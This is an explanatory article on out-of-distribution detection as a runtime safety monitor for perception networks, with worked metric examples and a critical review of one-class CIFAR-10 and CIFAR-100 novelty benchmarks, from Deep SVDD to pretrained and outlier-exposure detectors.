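# Out-of-distribution detection as a safety monitor for neural networks: one-class novelty benchmarks and their limits

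## What is a novelty monitor, and what is it meant to catch?

A novelty monitor is a component that runs beside a neural network and raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the network's training data. Engineers want such monitors for machines that act on camera images, such as self-driving cars, surgical robots, and drones that must pick a landing spot in a city. Most of the research is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a term that Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date to 2017. The aim, in their driving example, is for a car to warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene or an object that its training data never contained. Researchers mostly test these monitors on standard collections of labelled photographs, and it is far from clear how well a good score on those tests predicts performance on the road.

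### Why a classifier needs one

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Take a small one whose list is car, pedestrian and cyclist. For each image it computes one raw number per class, *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, and a formula called the softmax turns these into shares that add up to 100%:

*p*ₖ = exp(*a*ₖ) / (exp(*a*₁) + exp(*a*₂) + exp(*a*₃))

Now a horse walks into the lane, and the raw numbers are 6, 2 and 1. The share for "car" is 403 / (403 + 7.4 + 2.7), or about 98%. Raw numbers of −4, −8 and −9 would give the same share, because only the differences between them matter. The formula compares the three answers with each other and has no term for "none of these".

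*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from driving research. A network labels every pixel of a street scene with a class from Cityscapes, a dataset of urban driving images that has no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network can only give its pixels a wrong label. More training on the same classes cannot fix this, so engineers look for a separate check.

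### How the monitor works, step by step

1. The camera delivers an image *x* to the driving network and to the monitor.
2. A network turns *x* into a feature vector *z*, the list of numbers by which one of its inner layers represents the image. Some monitors skip this step and work on the pixels.
3. A scoring rule turns *z* into a single number, the novelty score *s*(*x*). One simple rule is the distance from *z* to the nearest training example.
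4. The monitor compares *s*(*x*) with a threshold τ that engineers fixed before deployment.
5. If the score exceeds τ, the monitor raises an alarm.
6. The vehicle falls back on something safer, for instance a human driver, a simpler controller or the brakes.

The scoring rule is based on a statistical definition of an anomaly. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, call an input *x* an anomaly when *p*⁺(*x*) ≤ τ, where *p*⁺ is the probability density of normal data and τ is a threshold. Such an input lies where normal data almost never fall. Nobody knows *p*⁺ for images of roads, so monitors use the novelty score as a stand-in. The score is meant to be high where the density is low, and much of the argument about these monitors is over how well it does this.

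Choosing the threshold τ means deciding how many false alarms to accept. A common method is to run the monitor on normal images held out from training and set τ so that 95% of them pass. This method uses no novel images, so it doesn't show how many of them the monitor will catch.

### Where to attach it

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) divides the monitored network into two parts. The first turns the input *x* into the inner representation *z*, and the second turns *z* into the output *y*. A monitor can read *x*, *z* or *y*.

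A monitor that reads *x* works on the raw image. Simple image statistics can reveal a failing sensor, odd lighting or water drops on the lens, but Ferreira and colleagues judge them poor at spotting a new kind of object, which may be as sharp and well lit as anything in the training set. A more capable version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. A bad rebuild suggests an unfamiliar image. Input monitors are easy to add because they work without access to the driving network. However, the monitor and the driving network can learn different features from the same images, so the monitor may give a low score to an image that the driving network handles badly.

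Monitors that read *z* use the driving network's own representation. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one design in which engineers record each neuron's range of values during training, and the monitor flags an input whose values fall outside those ranges. Another design groups the training features into clusters and measures an input's distance to the cluster centres. These methods use richer information but need more computing, and someone has to choose the layer. Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance on that choice, and the best layer varies by dataset.

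Monitoring the output *y* takes the least computation. The oldest method flags any image whose top softmax probability is low, but it misses the horse above, whose top probability is 98%. Other output monitors check whether successive outputs make sense together. For example, if a pedestrian repeatedly appears and disappears between video frames, the network has probably made a mistake.

### What counts as unfamiliar

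In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data, and OOD inputs come from a different one. The sources can differ in two separate ways. Under *covariate shift* the inputs change but the right label for any given input stays the same, and under *semantic shift* new classes appear. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the terms this way. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, with night-time driving as an example of covariate shift and an unknown bicycle as an example of semantic shift. An unknown bicycle at night could involve both. Ferreira and colleagues use different terms, calling new classes "novelty" and keeping "semantic shift" for odd-looking members of known classes, such as an overturned truck.

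Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should react to covariate shift at all. Yang and colleagues note that most of the field aims to detect only new classes, since a good network ought to keep working when the light or the weather changes. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a network should answer only on inputs just like its training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* argues that a monitor should also react to driving at night, because the network could well get worse even at familiar classes. Both positions seem partly right. The answer for a particular car depends on whether its network still works in the dark, which a comparison with the training data cannot establish alone.

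Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish further cases using the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign lies inside those conditions, but the network has only a few training images of it. Hodge and colleagues also count it as a gap in the model when the network fails to learn an ordinary sign because of poor training settings. That sign is familiar, though, so a monitor that measures unfamiliarity would not be expected to flag it.

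Novel inputs also vary in how closely they resemble the training data. *Near* OOD inputs resemble it closely, and *far* OOD inputs plainly do not. For a network trained on cars and bicycles, a mobility scooter is near and a page of handwriting is far. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a benchmark that sorts unseen classes into "Easy" and "Hard" sets by how close they are in meaning to the training classes. However, closeness in meaning does not always match closeness in pixels. Ruff and colleagues show a white cat that is more similar, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to the other cats, so a monitor that relies on colour and texture would accept the dog as a cat.

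### Why the monitor learns from normal data alone

One-class classification means learning to recognise "normal" from normal examples only. The "one class" can be very broad. For a driving monitor, it is everything in the training footage, including cars, trees and pedestrians.

Safety engineers use this setting because they have no training images of future surprises. Hodge and colleagues point out that collecting OOD examples can be expensive and dangerous, especially when the scenario involves a serious accident. Robotics has the same problem, and *Fare* (2025), a framework for robots that navigate by camera, trains its detector without explicit failure data. Even a large collection of anomalies would not be enough, according to Ruff and colleagues, because anomalies are too diverse for any sample to characterise them all.

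However, Yang and colleagues report that detectors trained on some collected outliers, a practice called outlier exposure, can in general do much better. They add that the gain can depend heavily on how the collected outliers relate to the ones that turn up later. A monitor trained with deer and sofas as its outliers may be excellent at detecting them, but this helps very little if the main concern is something else.

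Learning from normal data assumes that most of it fits in a small, bounded region of the input space, so that a boundary around that region leaves out nearly everything else. Ruff and colleagues call this the concentration assumption. It also helps if the region doesn't change over time. When the lighting changes or a manufacturer fits a different camera, normal images fall outside the boundary and set off false alarms.

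To test a one-class monitor, researchers usually borrow a labelled image collection, declare one of its classes normal and treat the others as novel.

### Measuring a monitor on ten images

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a monitor gives these invented novelty scores to four novel and six normal road images.

| Image | Truth | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Deer in the lane | novel | 0.95 |
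| Car ahead against a low sun | normal | 0.85 |
| Sofa in the lane | novel | 0.80 |
| Fallen tree | novel | 0.70 |
| Crowded crossing | normal | 0.55 |
| Bus at a stop | normal | 0.40 |
| Mobility scooter | novel | 0.35 |
| Parked cars | normal | 0.25 |
| Cyclist | normal | 0.20 |
| Empty road | normal | 0.10 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the monitor flags the top five images. The **true positive rate** (TPR, or recall) is the share of novel images that it flags, here 3 of 4 (75%). The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of normal images that it flags, here 2 of 6 (33%). **Precision** is the share of flagged images that are novel, here 3 of 5 (60%). Precision also depends on the ratio of novel to normal images. Adding a second copy of each normal image would leave TPR and FPR unchanged but lower precision to 3 of 7 (43%).

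All three figures change with the threshold. **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. With 4 novel and 6 normal images, there are 24 pairs. The deer outscores all 6 normal images, the sofa and the tree outscore 5 each, and the scooter outscores 3. The novel image therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, for an AUROC of 79%. Random scores would give 50% on average. AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but it does not provide the specific threshold that a monitor in a car needs.

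**FPR95** is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the novel inputs. With only four novel images, that means catching all four, so the lowest score among them, the scooter's 0.35, alone determines the threshold. At that threshold the monitor also flags the low sun, the crossing and the bus, so FPR95 is 3 of 6, or 50%.

Papers differ on which inputs they call "positive". Ferreira and colleagues use the word for the inputs that a monitor ought to reject, as in the calculations above, whereas Yang and colleagues use it for normal inputs. FPR95 then means the share of novel images that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of normal images. With only six normal images, it must accept all six, so the threshold has to be just above 0.85, and the monitor also accepts the sofa, the tree and the scooter. This makes FPR95 75% instead of 50% for the same ten scores. The AUROC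 is the same under both conventions.

### From a 1992 driving network to the current surveys

Statisticians were defining "discordant observations" in the nineteenth century, as Ruff and colleagues recount. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes an early monitor for a self-driving vehicle. Pomerleau had trained a small network to steer from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels, using about three minutes of a person's driving. He then added a second set of outputs that had to reconstruct the input image from the same hidden units used for steering. Because there were far fewer hidden units than pixels, they could encode only features that recurred in training, mainly road edges and lane markings. The network would therefore reconstruct images of an unfamiliar road poorly.

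The score was one minus the correlation between the image *I* and its reconstruction *R*:

*s* = 1 − (mean(*I*·*R*) − mean(*I*)·mean(*R*)) / (σ_*I* · σ_*R*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values. Pomerleau preferred correlation to plain distance because it ignores overall differences in brightness and contrast, which can vary even on a familiar road. On a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street, this score tracked the network's steering error with a correlation of 0.92. The vehicle used it to set its speed, driving faster when the reconstruction was good, and to choose between networks trained for different kinds of road.

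That number is impressive, but it comes from a very short road. Pomerleau attributed the success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations, and a large modern driving network does not obviously meet either condition.

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces the later field to work on novelty detection from 2003 and on open-set recognition, in which a classifier must reject unknown classes, from 2013. Richter and Roy (2017) brought the reconstruction idea back in robotics with *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*. Their robot steered by a deep network in familiar surroundings, where it travelled 50% faster than a cautious baseline. When an autoencoder marked the camera image as novel, the robot returned to the cautious behaviour and collected new training data as it travelled. Richter and Roy concluded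 that such a robot could enter arbitrary environments without concern for whether its training had been appropriate, but this follows only if the autoencoder catches the novelty that matters.

The conclusions in surveys from 2025 are more cautious. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every safety risk and recommend combining several. Hodge and colleagues still list the gap between detecting far and near OOD inputs as an open problem and find only limited work on verifying these detectors in safety-critical domains.

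## How does a one-class novelty benchmark work?

CIFAR-10 is the standard image collection for testing one-class detectors. It holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The benchmark treats one class as normal and the other nine as novel.

### The one-versus-rest protocol

*Deep Anomaly Detection by Residual Adaptation* (Deecke, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) describes the benchmark as ten separate tasks, one for each choice of normal class, such as dogs.

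1. Researchers take the 5,000 dogs from the CIFAR-10 training images and set the other 45,000 images aside.
2. They train a detector on the dogs alone.
3. The detector computes a novelty score for each of the 10,000 test images, of which 1,000 show dogs and 9,000 show something else.
4. Researchers use the test labels to compute AUROC, here over 9 million pairs of a dog and a non-dog.
5. They repeat all this with a fresh detector for each of the other nine classes, then average the ten results.

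The benchmark uses class labels only to select the training images and to check the detector's answers. If the training class is dogs, the detector has to give cats and ships higher novelty scores than dogs, but it doesn't have to tell cats from ships.

Nine in ten of the test images are novel, whereas a car would presumably meet mostly familiar ones. This imbalance does not distort AUROC, but it would inflate precision. A detector that flagged every image would have a precision of 90%.

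The same procedure works on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 narrower classes grouped into 20 superclasses such as fish, trees and people. *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation* (Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues, 2022) treats each superclass as one normal class, which requires 20 experiments instead of 100. Some of the boundaries are rather odd. Buses, bicycles and trains belong to "vehicles 1", while tractors belong to "vehicles 2", so a detector trained on "vehicles 1" has to accept a bus and reject a tractor.

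Researchers also vary the procedure, so two scores on the same benchmark may come from somewhat different tests. Deecke and colleagues train on every normal image in the training set, whereas Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, train on 80% of them and keep the rest for validation. Some researchers also add outside images.

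### The one-class support vector machine

The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) dates from around 2000 and needs no neural network. An ordinary SVM separates two classes with a flat boundary. The one-class version uses the origin of the coordinate system in place of the missing second class (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021, *One-Class Classification*). It looks for the boundary farthest from the origin that keeps most of the training data on the side away from the origin.

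A function Φ first maps each training image *x*ᵢ into a new space. The task is then to

minimise ½‖*w*‖² + (1/(ν*N*)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − *b*

subject to ⟨*w*, Φ(*x*ᵢ)⟩ ≥ *b* − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here *w* is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, *b* is the offset, *N* is the number of training images, and ξᵢ measures how far image *i* falls on the wrong side. The constant ν sets how heavily these violations are penalized.

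Nobody has to compute Φ itself. The solution depends only on a kernel *K*(*x*, *x*′), a measure of how similar two images are. A common choice is exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their pixels differ. The novelty score is

*s*(*x*) = *b* − Σᵢ αᵢ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*)

An image scores low if it resembles the training images that have large weights αᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(ν*N*).

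Because of that limit, ν caps the share of training images that the boundary leaves out. Suppose ν is 0.1 and there are 5,000 dog images. No weight can then exceed 1/500, so at least 500 images must share the total weight. Every image on the wrong side of the boundary has the maximum weight, so at most 500 can be there. At ν = 1 all the weights are equal, and the sum becomes a plain density estimate, an average of bumps centred on the training images.

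A closely related method, support vector data description (SVDD), finds the smallest sphere that encloses most of the training data. Perera and colleagues show that SVDD and the one-class SVM are equivalent when the kernel depends only on the difference between two images, as it does here. The one-class SVM therefore also measures distance to a single centre, but in the space that Φ produces rather than in pixel space.

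This kernel is weak because it compares images pixel by pixel, so a dog and a cat of the same colour can score as similar. Ruff and colleagues add that similar backgrounds can have the same effect, even when the objects in front are completely different.

### Deep SVDD and its collapse

Deep SVDD, from 2018, keeps the sphere but replaces the fixed function Φ with a neural network φ that learns its features from the normal images. Chong and colleagues give the training objective as

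minimise (1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖φ(*x*ᵢ; *W*) − *c*‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖*W*ˡ‖²

The first term is the average squared distance between the *n* training features and a centre *c*. The second is weight decay, which keeps the network's weights *W* small, with λ setting its strength. To choose *c*, researchers pass the training images through the network once before training and take the mean of the resulting features. They then keep *c* fixed while training pulls the features towards it. The novelty score of a new image is the distance between its features and *c*.

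A "soft-boundary" version shrinks a sphere of radius *R* and penalises only the images outside it. At each step it resets *R* so that a chosen share of the training images, again called ν, stays outside.

Training a network to map thousands of different dog images into a small ball is meant to make it learn what dogs have in common, so that a cat, which lacks those features, lands outside the ball. However, the objective doesn't require the cat to land outside, and there is a much easier way to bring the dogs together than learning their common features.

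Most networks have bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. Training can therefore set every weight to zero and make the last bias equal to *c*. The network then outputs *c* for every image, and both terms of the objective are zero, the best possible value. In this failure, which researchers call hypersphere collapse, dogs, cats and ships all have a novelty score of 0, so AUROC is 50%.

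The usual precautions are restrictions on the network:

- It has no bias terms, so with all weights at zero it can output only zero.
- The centre *c* is somewhere other than that zero output.
- Its activation functions are unbounded. A bounded unit that is stuck at its upper limit outputs a constant, which the next layer can use as a bias.

Chong and colleagues object that a network without bias terms may learn worse features. One alternative they propose keeps the biases and adds a penalty, max{0, *d* − *V*}, where *V* is the variance of the features within a batch of training images and *d* is a threshold that falls during training. If the features bunch up too much, *V* drops below *d* and the loss rises. They report that networks with such penalties generally do better than standard Deep SVDD.

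These precautions rule out a complete collapse, but a milder version seems possible, in which the network maps both dogs and most cats close to *c*. Perera and colleagues say that one-class features should be compact, so that images of the same class lie close together, and descriptive, so that images of different classes lie apart. The Deep SVDD objective rewards only compactness.

### The Ranjbar monitor

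Ranjbar and colleagues start instead by training a network to tell the normal images apart, and only then measure where the features lie.

The training method, called instance discrimination, treats each image as its own class. With 5,000 dogs, the network faces a 5,000-way classification problem in which every class has one member. The network, a ResNet-18 (a standard image network with 18 layers), turns each image into a feature vector *v* of 128 numbers and scales it to length 1. Every image thus becomes a point on the surface of a sphere in 128 dimensions. The probability that an image with vector *v* is training image *i* is

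*P*(*i* | *v*) = exp(*v*ᵢᵀ*v* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼᵀ*v* / *T*)

where *v*ᵢ is the stored vector of image *i* and the constant *T* controls how sharply the formula favours the best match. Because all the vectors have length 1, the product *v*ᵢᵀ*v* is the cosine of the angle between them. Training adjusts the network to make −Σᵢ log *P*(*i* | *v*ᵢ) as small as possible, so each dog's vector has to match its own stored copy better than the copies of the other 4,999 dogs.

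A memory bank holds the vectors, which start out random. Each round of training uses the vectors from the round before. The sum over *j* is slow to compute for large collections, so Ranjbar and colleagues compare each image with a random sample of the others.

Ranjbar and colleagues argue, drawing on earlier work on instance discrimination, that this training helps with novelty because the resulting features capture visual similarity. Images that look alike end up close together, even though the training tries to separate them and does not require any dog to resemble another.

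Collapse does not minimize the loss here. If every image had the same vector, each dog would get a probability of 1/5,000, and the loss per image would be log 5,000, or about 8.5, which is no better than guessing.

After training, Ranjbar and colleagues fit a probability distribution to the vectors. They use the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere:

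*p*(*v*) = *C*(κ) exp(κ μᵀ*v*)

The vector μ, also of length 1, is the mean direction of the training features, and κ describes how tightly they cluster around it. The factor *C*(κ) makes the total probability equal 1. In 128 dimensions it is κ⁶³ / ((2π)⁶⁴ *I*₆₃(κ)), where *I*₆₃ is a modified Bessel function. A low density means a novel image, so the novelty score is

*s*(*x*) = −log *p*(*v*) = −log *C*(κ) − κ μᵀ*v*

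This score ranks images in much the same way as the distance in Deep SVDD, though it looks more sophisticated. Once the fit is complete, μ and κ are the same for every test image. Adding the constant −log *C*(κ) to every score and multiplying every μᵀ*v* by the positive constant κ therefore leaves the images in the same order.

For example, a test dog might have μᵀ*v* = 0.8 and a test cat μᵀ*v* = 0.5. If κ is 10, the cat's novelty score is higher by 10 × 0.3 = 3. If κ is 100, it is higher by 30. The cat ranks as more novel in both cases, and AUROC depends only on the ranking, so κ has no effect on it.

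The ranking is also a ranking by distance. Since *v* and μ both have length 1,

‖*v* − μ‖² = 2 − 2μᵀ*v*

and a smaller μᵀ*v* always means a larger distance from μ. The monitor therefore measures how far an image lies from a single mean direction. This remains true if engineers set the alarm threshold by letting 95% of held-out normal images pass, because the same images pass whatever the value of κ.

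A single mean direction is a strong simplification. If a class contains two visually distinct groups, such as airplanes in the sky and airplanes on a runway, their mean may lie between the groups and close to neither. The two stages also conflict somewhat, since training pushes the normal images apart and the fit then models them as gathered around one point. Ranjbar and colleagues note that a mixture of several von Mises-Fisher distributions could raise benchmark scores but make the method less general, and they leave it out. In a mixture, κ would affect the ranking because it would determine how much the nearest centre counts compared with the others.

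### The CIFAR results

Ranjbar and colleagues compare their monitor with nine other detectors, including their own 2020 version, which fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features and scored images by Mahalanobis distance. This distance scales each direction by how much the training data vary along it. These are the AUROC scores for four of the ten detectors on CIFAR-10, in percent, averaged over ten runs.

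| Normal class | One-class SVM | Deep SVDD | Gaussian predecessor | Ranjbar monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 61.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 | 80.2 |
| Automobile | 63.8 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 78.3 |
| Bird | 50.0 | 50.8 | 79.0 | 71.1 |
| Cat | 55.9 | 59.1 | 74.5 | 72.1 |
| Deer | 66.0 | 60.9 | 71.9 | 69.5 |
| Dog | 62.4 | 65.7 | 72.0 | 79.8 |
| Frog | 74.7 | 67.7 | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| Horse | 62.6 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 77.2 |
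| Ship | 74.9 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 83.6 |
| Truck | 75.9 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 80.2 |
| **Average** | **64.8** | **64.8** | **74.6** | **77.4** |

The monitor has the best average AUROC of the ten detectors, 77.4%, but it still rates the normal image as more novel than the novel one in more than a fifth of the pairs.

The averages obscure large differences between classes. Deep SVDD and the one-class SVM both average 64.8%, but Deep SVDD scores higher on seven classes and much lower on frogs and deer. The monitor scores 2.8 points higher than its predecessor on average, but 7.9 points lower on birds and 2.4 points lower on both cats and deer. Ranjbar and colleagues report no spread across their ten runs, so the smaller gaps are hard to interpret, but the gap on birds looks too large to be noise.

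Some detectors do worse than chance on particular classes. AD-GAN, which uses an image-generating network, scores 73.5% with deer as the normal class but 37.8% with trucks. Reversing its output would improve its score on trucks. Readers couldn't infer either result from its average of 55.3%.

Even the score for a single class is an average over the nine other classes, each treated as novel. The monitor scores 78.3% when automobiles are the normal class. A detector that scored 82% against each of eight other classes but only 50%, the level of chance, against trucks would average almost the same, 78.4%. Ranjbar and colleagues do not break their results down this way, so we cannot tell from the table whether the monitor separates automobiles from similar classes such as trucks or mainly from frogs and birds, a difference that would matter a lot for a monitor used in a car.

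On CIFAR-100, Ranjbar and colleagues compare the monitor with only three other detectors, which don't include Deep SVDD or the Gaussian predecessor. The monitor scores highest on 19 of the 20 superclasses. The unweighted mean of the published scores is 74.2% for the monitor and 62.6% for the one-class SVM.

The exception is natural scenes, where the one-class SVM scores 83.0% and the monitor 73.0%. Natural scenes are the one-class SVM's best superclass by more than 11 points. A plausible explanation is that photographs of sea, clouds and plains share large areas of similar colour, which are easy to detect by comparing pixels. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

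### How the numbers have aged

By 2022, other methods already had published CIFAR-10 scores above 77.4%. The comparison by Ranjbar and colleagues omits a 2018 method that trains a network to recognise which geometric transformation, such as a rotation, was applied to a normal image. The method treats an image as novel if the network has trouble recognising the transformations applied to it. Deecke and colleagues list this method at 86.0% in their 2020 comparison. It scores much higher than the Ranjbar monitor on automobiles (95.7% against 78.3%) but lower on airplanes (74.7% against 80.2%). Detectors that start from pretrained features score higher still, and Deecke and colleagues reached 99.0% with one that also trained on outside images.

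Newer does not always mean higher. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, ran the same ten CIFAR-10 tasks with an autoencoder, scoring each image by how badly the network rebuilds it. Their concern is that an autoencoder trained only to rebuild normal images may rebuild novel ones just as well. They therefore make a distorted copy *x̃* of each normal image *x*, for example by shuffling patches or colour channels, and feed the copy to the network. If *r* is the network's reconstruction and *D* measures the distance between two images, the extra training loss is

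*D*(*r*, *x*) + max{0, *a*·*D*(*x̃*, *x*) − *D*(*r*, *x̃*)}

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean image. The second pushes it away from the distorted copy until the distance between them is at least *a* times the size of the distortion. This raises the average AUROC from 69.0% for the plain autoencoder to 71.3%, and nesting a second autoencoder inside the first raises it to 71.7%.

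Yamaç and colleagues compare this with 64.8% for Deep SVDD, the same average as in the 2022 table. The two tables also give identical Deep SVDD figures for all ten classes. Separately trained networks would almost certainly not match that closely, so both tables probably reuse one set of published results, and the second does not independently confirm the first.

The 71.7% is lower than the Ranjbar monitor's 77.4% from four years earlier, but Yamaç and colleagues do not include that monitor in their comparison, and the two setups may differ in details such as the number of training images. They also checked each network every 20 training steps on a validation set of normal and novel images, and reported the test score of the version that did best on that set. This means they used novel images to choose when to stop training, though not for the training itself. An engineer preparing a monitor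 for unknown inputs would not have such a set. The comparison with the plain autoencoder is more informative because it keeps the architecture, data and training budget the same.

On CIFAR-100, the nested version averages 68.9%, about ten points below the 2018 transformation method in the same table. It scores highest on the natural scenes superclass, at 84.2%, which fits the idea that these images are easy to recognise from their pixels.

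The CIFAR-10 results also repeat a pattern from 2022. The nested autoencoder beats all 11 competitors in every class except birds, cats and deer, the same three where the Ranjbar monitor loses. A variational autoencoder, a common variant of the same design, wins on birds and deer with 67.9% and 74.8%, but it scores only 38.6% on both automobiles and trucks.

This may have more to do with the backgrounds of the photographs than with the birds or deer. The backgrounds are often plain sky or grass, which is easy to rebuild. In a separate experiment, Yamaç and colleagues found that a variational autoencoder rebuilt heavily blurred photographs better than sharp ones. A detector of this kind may give low novelty scores to any plain picture. It would then appear to work well when the normal class contains many plain pictures, and do worse than chance when the normal class is trucks.

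## What does a high score on a one-class benchmark measure?

The one-versus-rest benchmark measures how well a detector tells dogs from the other nine classes, but not how it does so. The detector may have learned what dogs have in common, as its designers hope. It may also rely on plain backgrounds, or it may already have learned what cats and ships look like from other photographs. The highest published scores come from detectors that had already learned from other photographs.

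### Outlier exposure

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tried a very simple form of outlier exposure, the practice of adding collected outliers to the training data. For each normal class, they trained an ordinary two-class classifier to separate the normal images from pictures in 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small photographs, after excluding everything that is also in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. If *p*(*x*) is the network's probability that image *x* is normal, training minimises

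−(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ) + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*(*x*ᵢ))]

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a normal image and 0 for an outlier. This classifier averaged 96.1% AUROC on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.1% for the best detector in the same comparison that used no outside images.

In theory, a new kind of novelty could easily land on the normal side of a two-class boundary, because the boundary separates the normal images from the training outliers but doesn't have to enclose the normal images. Ruff and colleagues therefore also tested a version that does enclose them, by setting *p*(*x*) = exp(−‖φ(*x*)‖²), where φ(*x*) is the feature vector. An image then counts as normal only if its features lie close to the origin. In practice they used a slightly different distance, which worked better. This version scored 95.9%, so enclosing the normal images made almost no difference.

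With only 128 outliers, the plain classifier was competitive with the best methods that used none. On a harder benchmark built from 30 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 64 outliers were enough to beat all earlier methods. Outliers from a single class also worked surprisingly well. These results are hard to reconcile with the view, in the 2020 review by Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, that anomalies are too diverse for any sample to characterise.

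The 2021 paper's explanation is that a natural photograph contains features at many scales, from fine texture to large shapes, so each outlier provides many examples of what is not normal. When Ruff and colleagues blurred the 64 ImageNet outliers to remove fine detail, performance dropped quickly.

Another, simpler explanation may be that the outliers closely resemble the benchmark's novel images. CIFAR-10's pictures come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so both sets share the same size, style and sort of everyday subjects. Engineers preparing a driving monitor could not count on having outliers so similar to the novel inputs it would later encounter. Ruff and colleagues do not claim that a classifier trained on outliers solves anomaly detection in general, and they recommend moving to harder benchmarks.

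### Pretrained features

Outside images can also come in through a pretrained network, one that somebody has already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet. Gui, Wu and Fan (2021), in *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection*, reached 97.0% on CIFAR-10 this way:

1. They pass every normal training image through the pretrained network and store the feature vectors.
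2. For a test image, they find the *k* stored vectors that are most similar to its own.
3. A small add-on network, trained on the normal class, adjusts all these vectors and combines the *k* neighbours into one reference vector.
4. The novelty score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the image's adjusted vector and the reference.

Only step 3 involves training on CIFAR-10. When Gui and colleagues left it out and used the plain average of the neighbours as the reference, the score was still 96.6%. Training on the normal class added only 0.4 points.

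Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021), in *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data*, used one fixed network for every task. They used the normal images only to calculate the means and covariances for a Mahalanobis distance. This method scored 93.8% with a network that had learned from ImageNet without labels, by matching altered copies of the same photograph. It scored 86.2% with a network trained to classify ImageNet, so pretraining does not guarantee good features.

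The detector from Deecke and colleagues, which reached 99.0%, started from a network that had already been trained on several of the nine classes it later had to flag as novel. The network was pretrained to classify ImageNet, and Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, point out that Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of that collection, includes kinds of dogs, cats, frogs and birds. Deecke and colleagues argue that the nine classes still count as unseen, and call them "true outliers", because the outliers they used in training came from CIFAR-100, which contains none of the CIFAR-10 classes.

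### The 2024 ranking review

Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Review for One-class Classification*, checked how common this is by looking up how each method worked in a public ranking of detectors on one-class CIFAR-10, as it stood on 19 April 2024. The top nine all used a pretrained network, and two of them also used outlier exposure. Of the 24 entries in their table, 14 used other classes in some way, including one that trained on labelled anomalies.

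CSI, in tenth place, was the highest-ranked entry that used only the normal class. It makes its own contrasting examples by rotating or otherwise altering normal images and treating the results as different images.

| Detector | Outside images | Mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | none | 64.8 |
| Ranjbar monitor | none | 77.4 |
| Transformation method (2018) | none | 86.0 |
| CSI | none | 94.3 |
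| Two-class classifier, Ruff and colleagues | 80 Million Tiny Images | 96.1 |
| Nearest neighbours with add-on, Gui and colleagues | ImageNet | 97.0 |
| Adapted network, Deecke and colleagues | ImageNet and CIFAR-100 | 99.0 |

Outside images account for only part of the differences between scores in the table. Better training methods raised scores from 64.8% to 94.3% without any outside images, while two of the pretrained methods in the ranking reached only 86.5% and 83.7% despite using them. Hayashi and colleagues suspect that these pretrained networks lost information about other classes while training on just one.

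The fifth entry in the ranking is CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned photographs. It scored 98.5% "zero-shot", meaning without any training on the benchmark's images. A score that high therefore does not require learning about the normal class from examples.

Hayashi and colleagues want one-class comparisons to exclude any method that uses real images of other classes. They also rule out unlabelled photographs, because these might contain those classes, but they accept artificial images.

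An engineer doesn't have to follow this rule. If a network pretrained on ImageNet helps a car notice a deer, it would be foolish to leave it out. Hayashi and colleagues accept this and call their own criticism "meaningless from an application point of view". A high score with outside images can therefore show that a component is useful. But it no longer estimates how well the monitor would detect something missing from both its driving footage and its pretraining images, which is when a car most needs a monitor.

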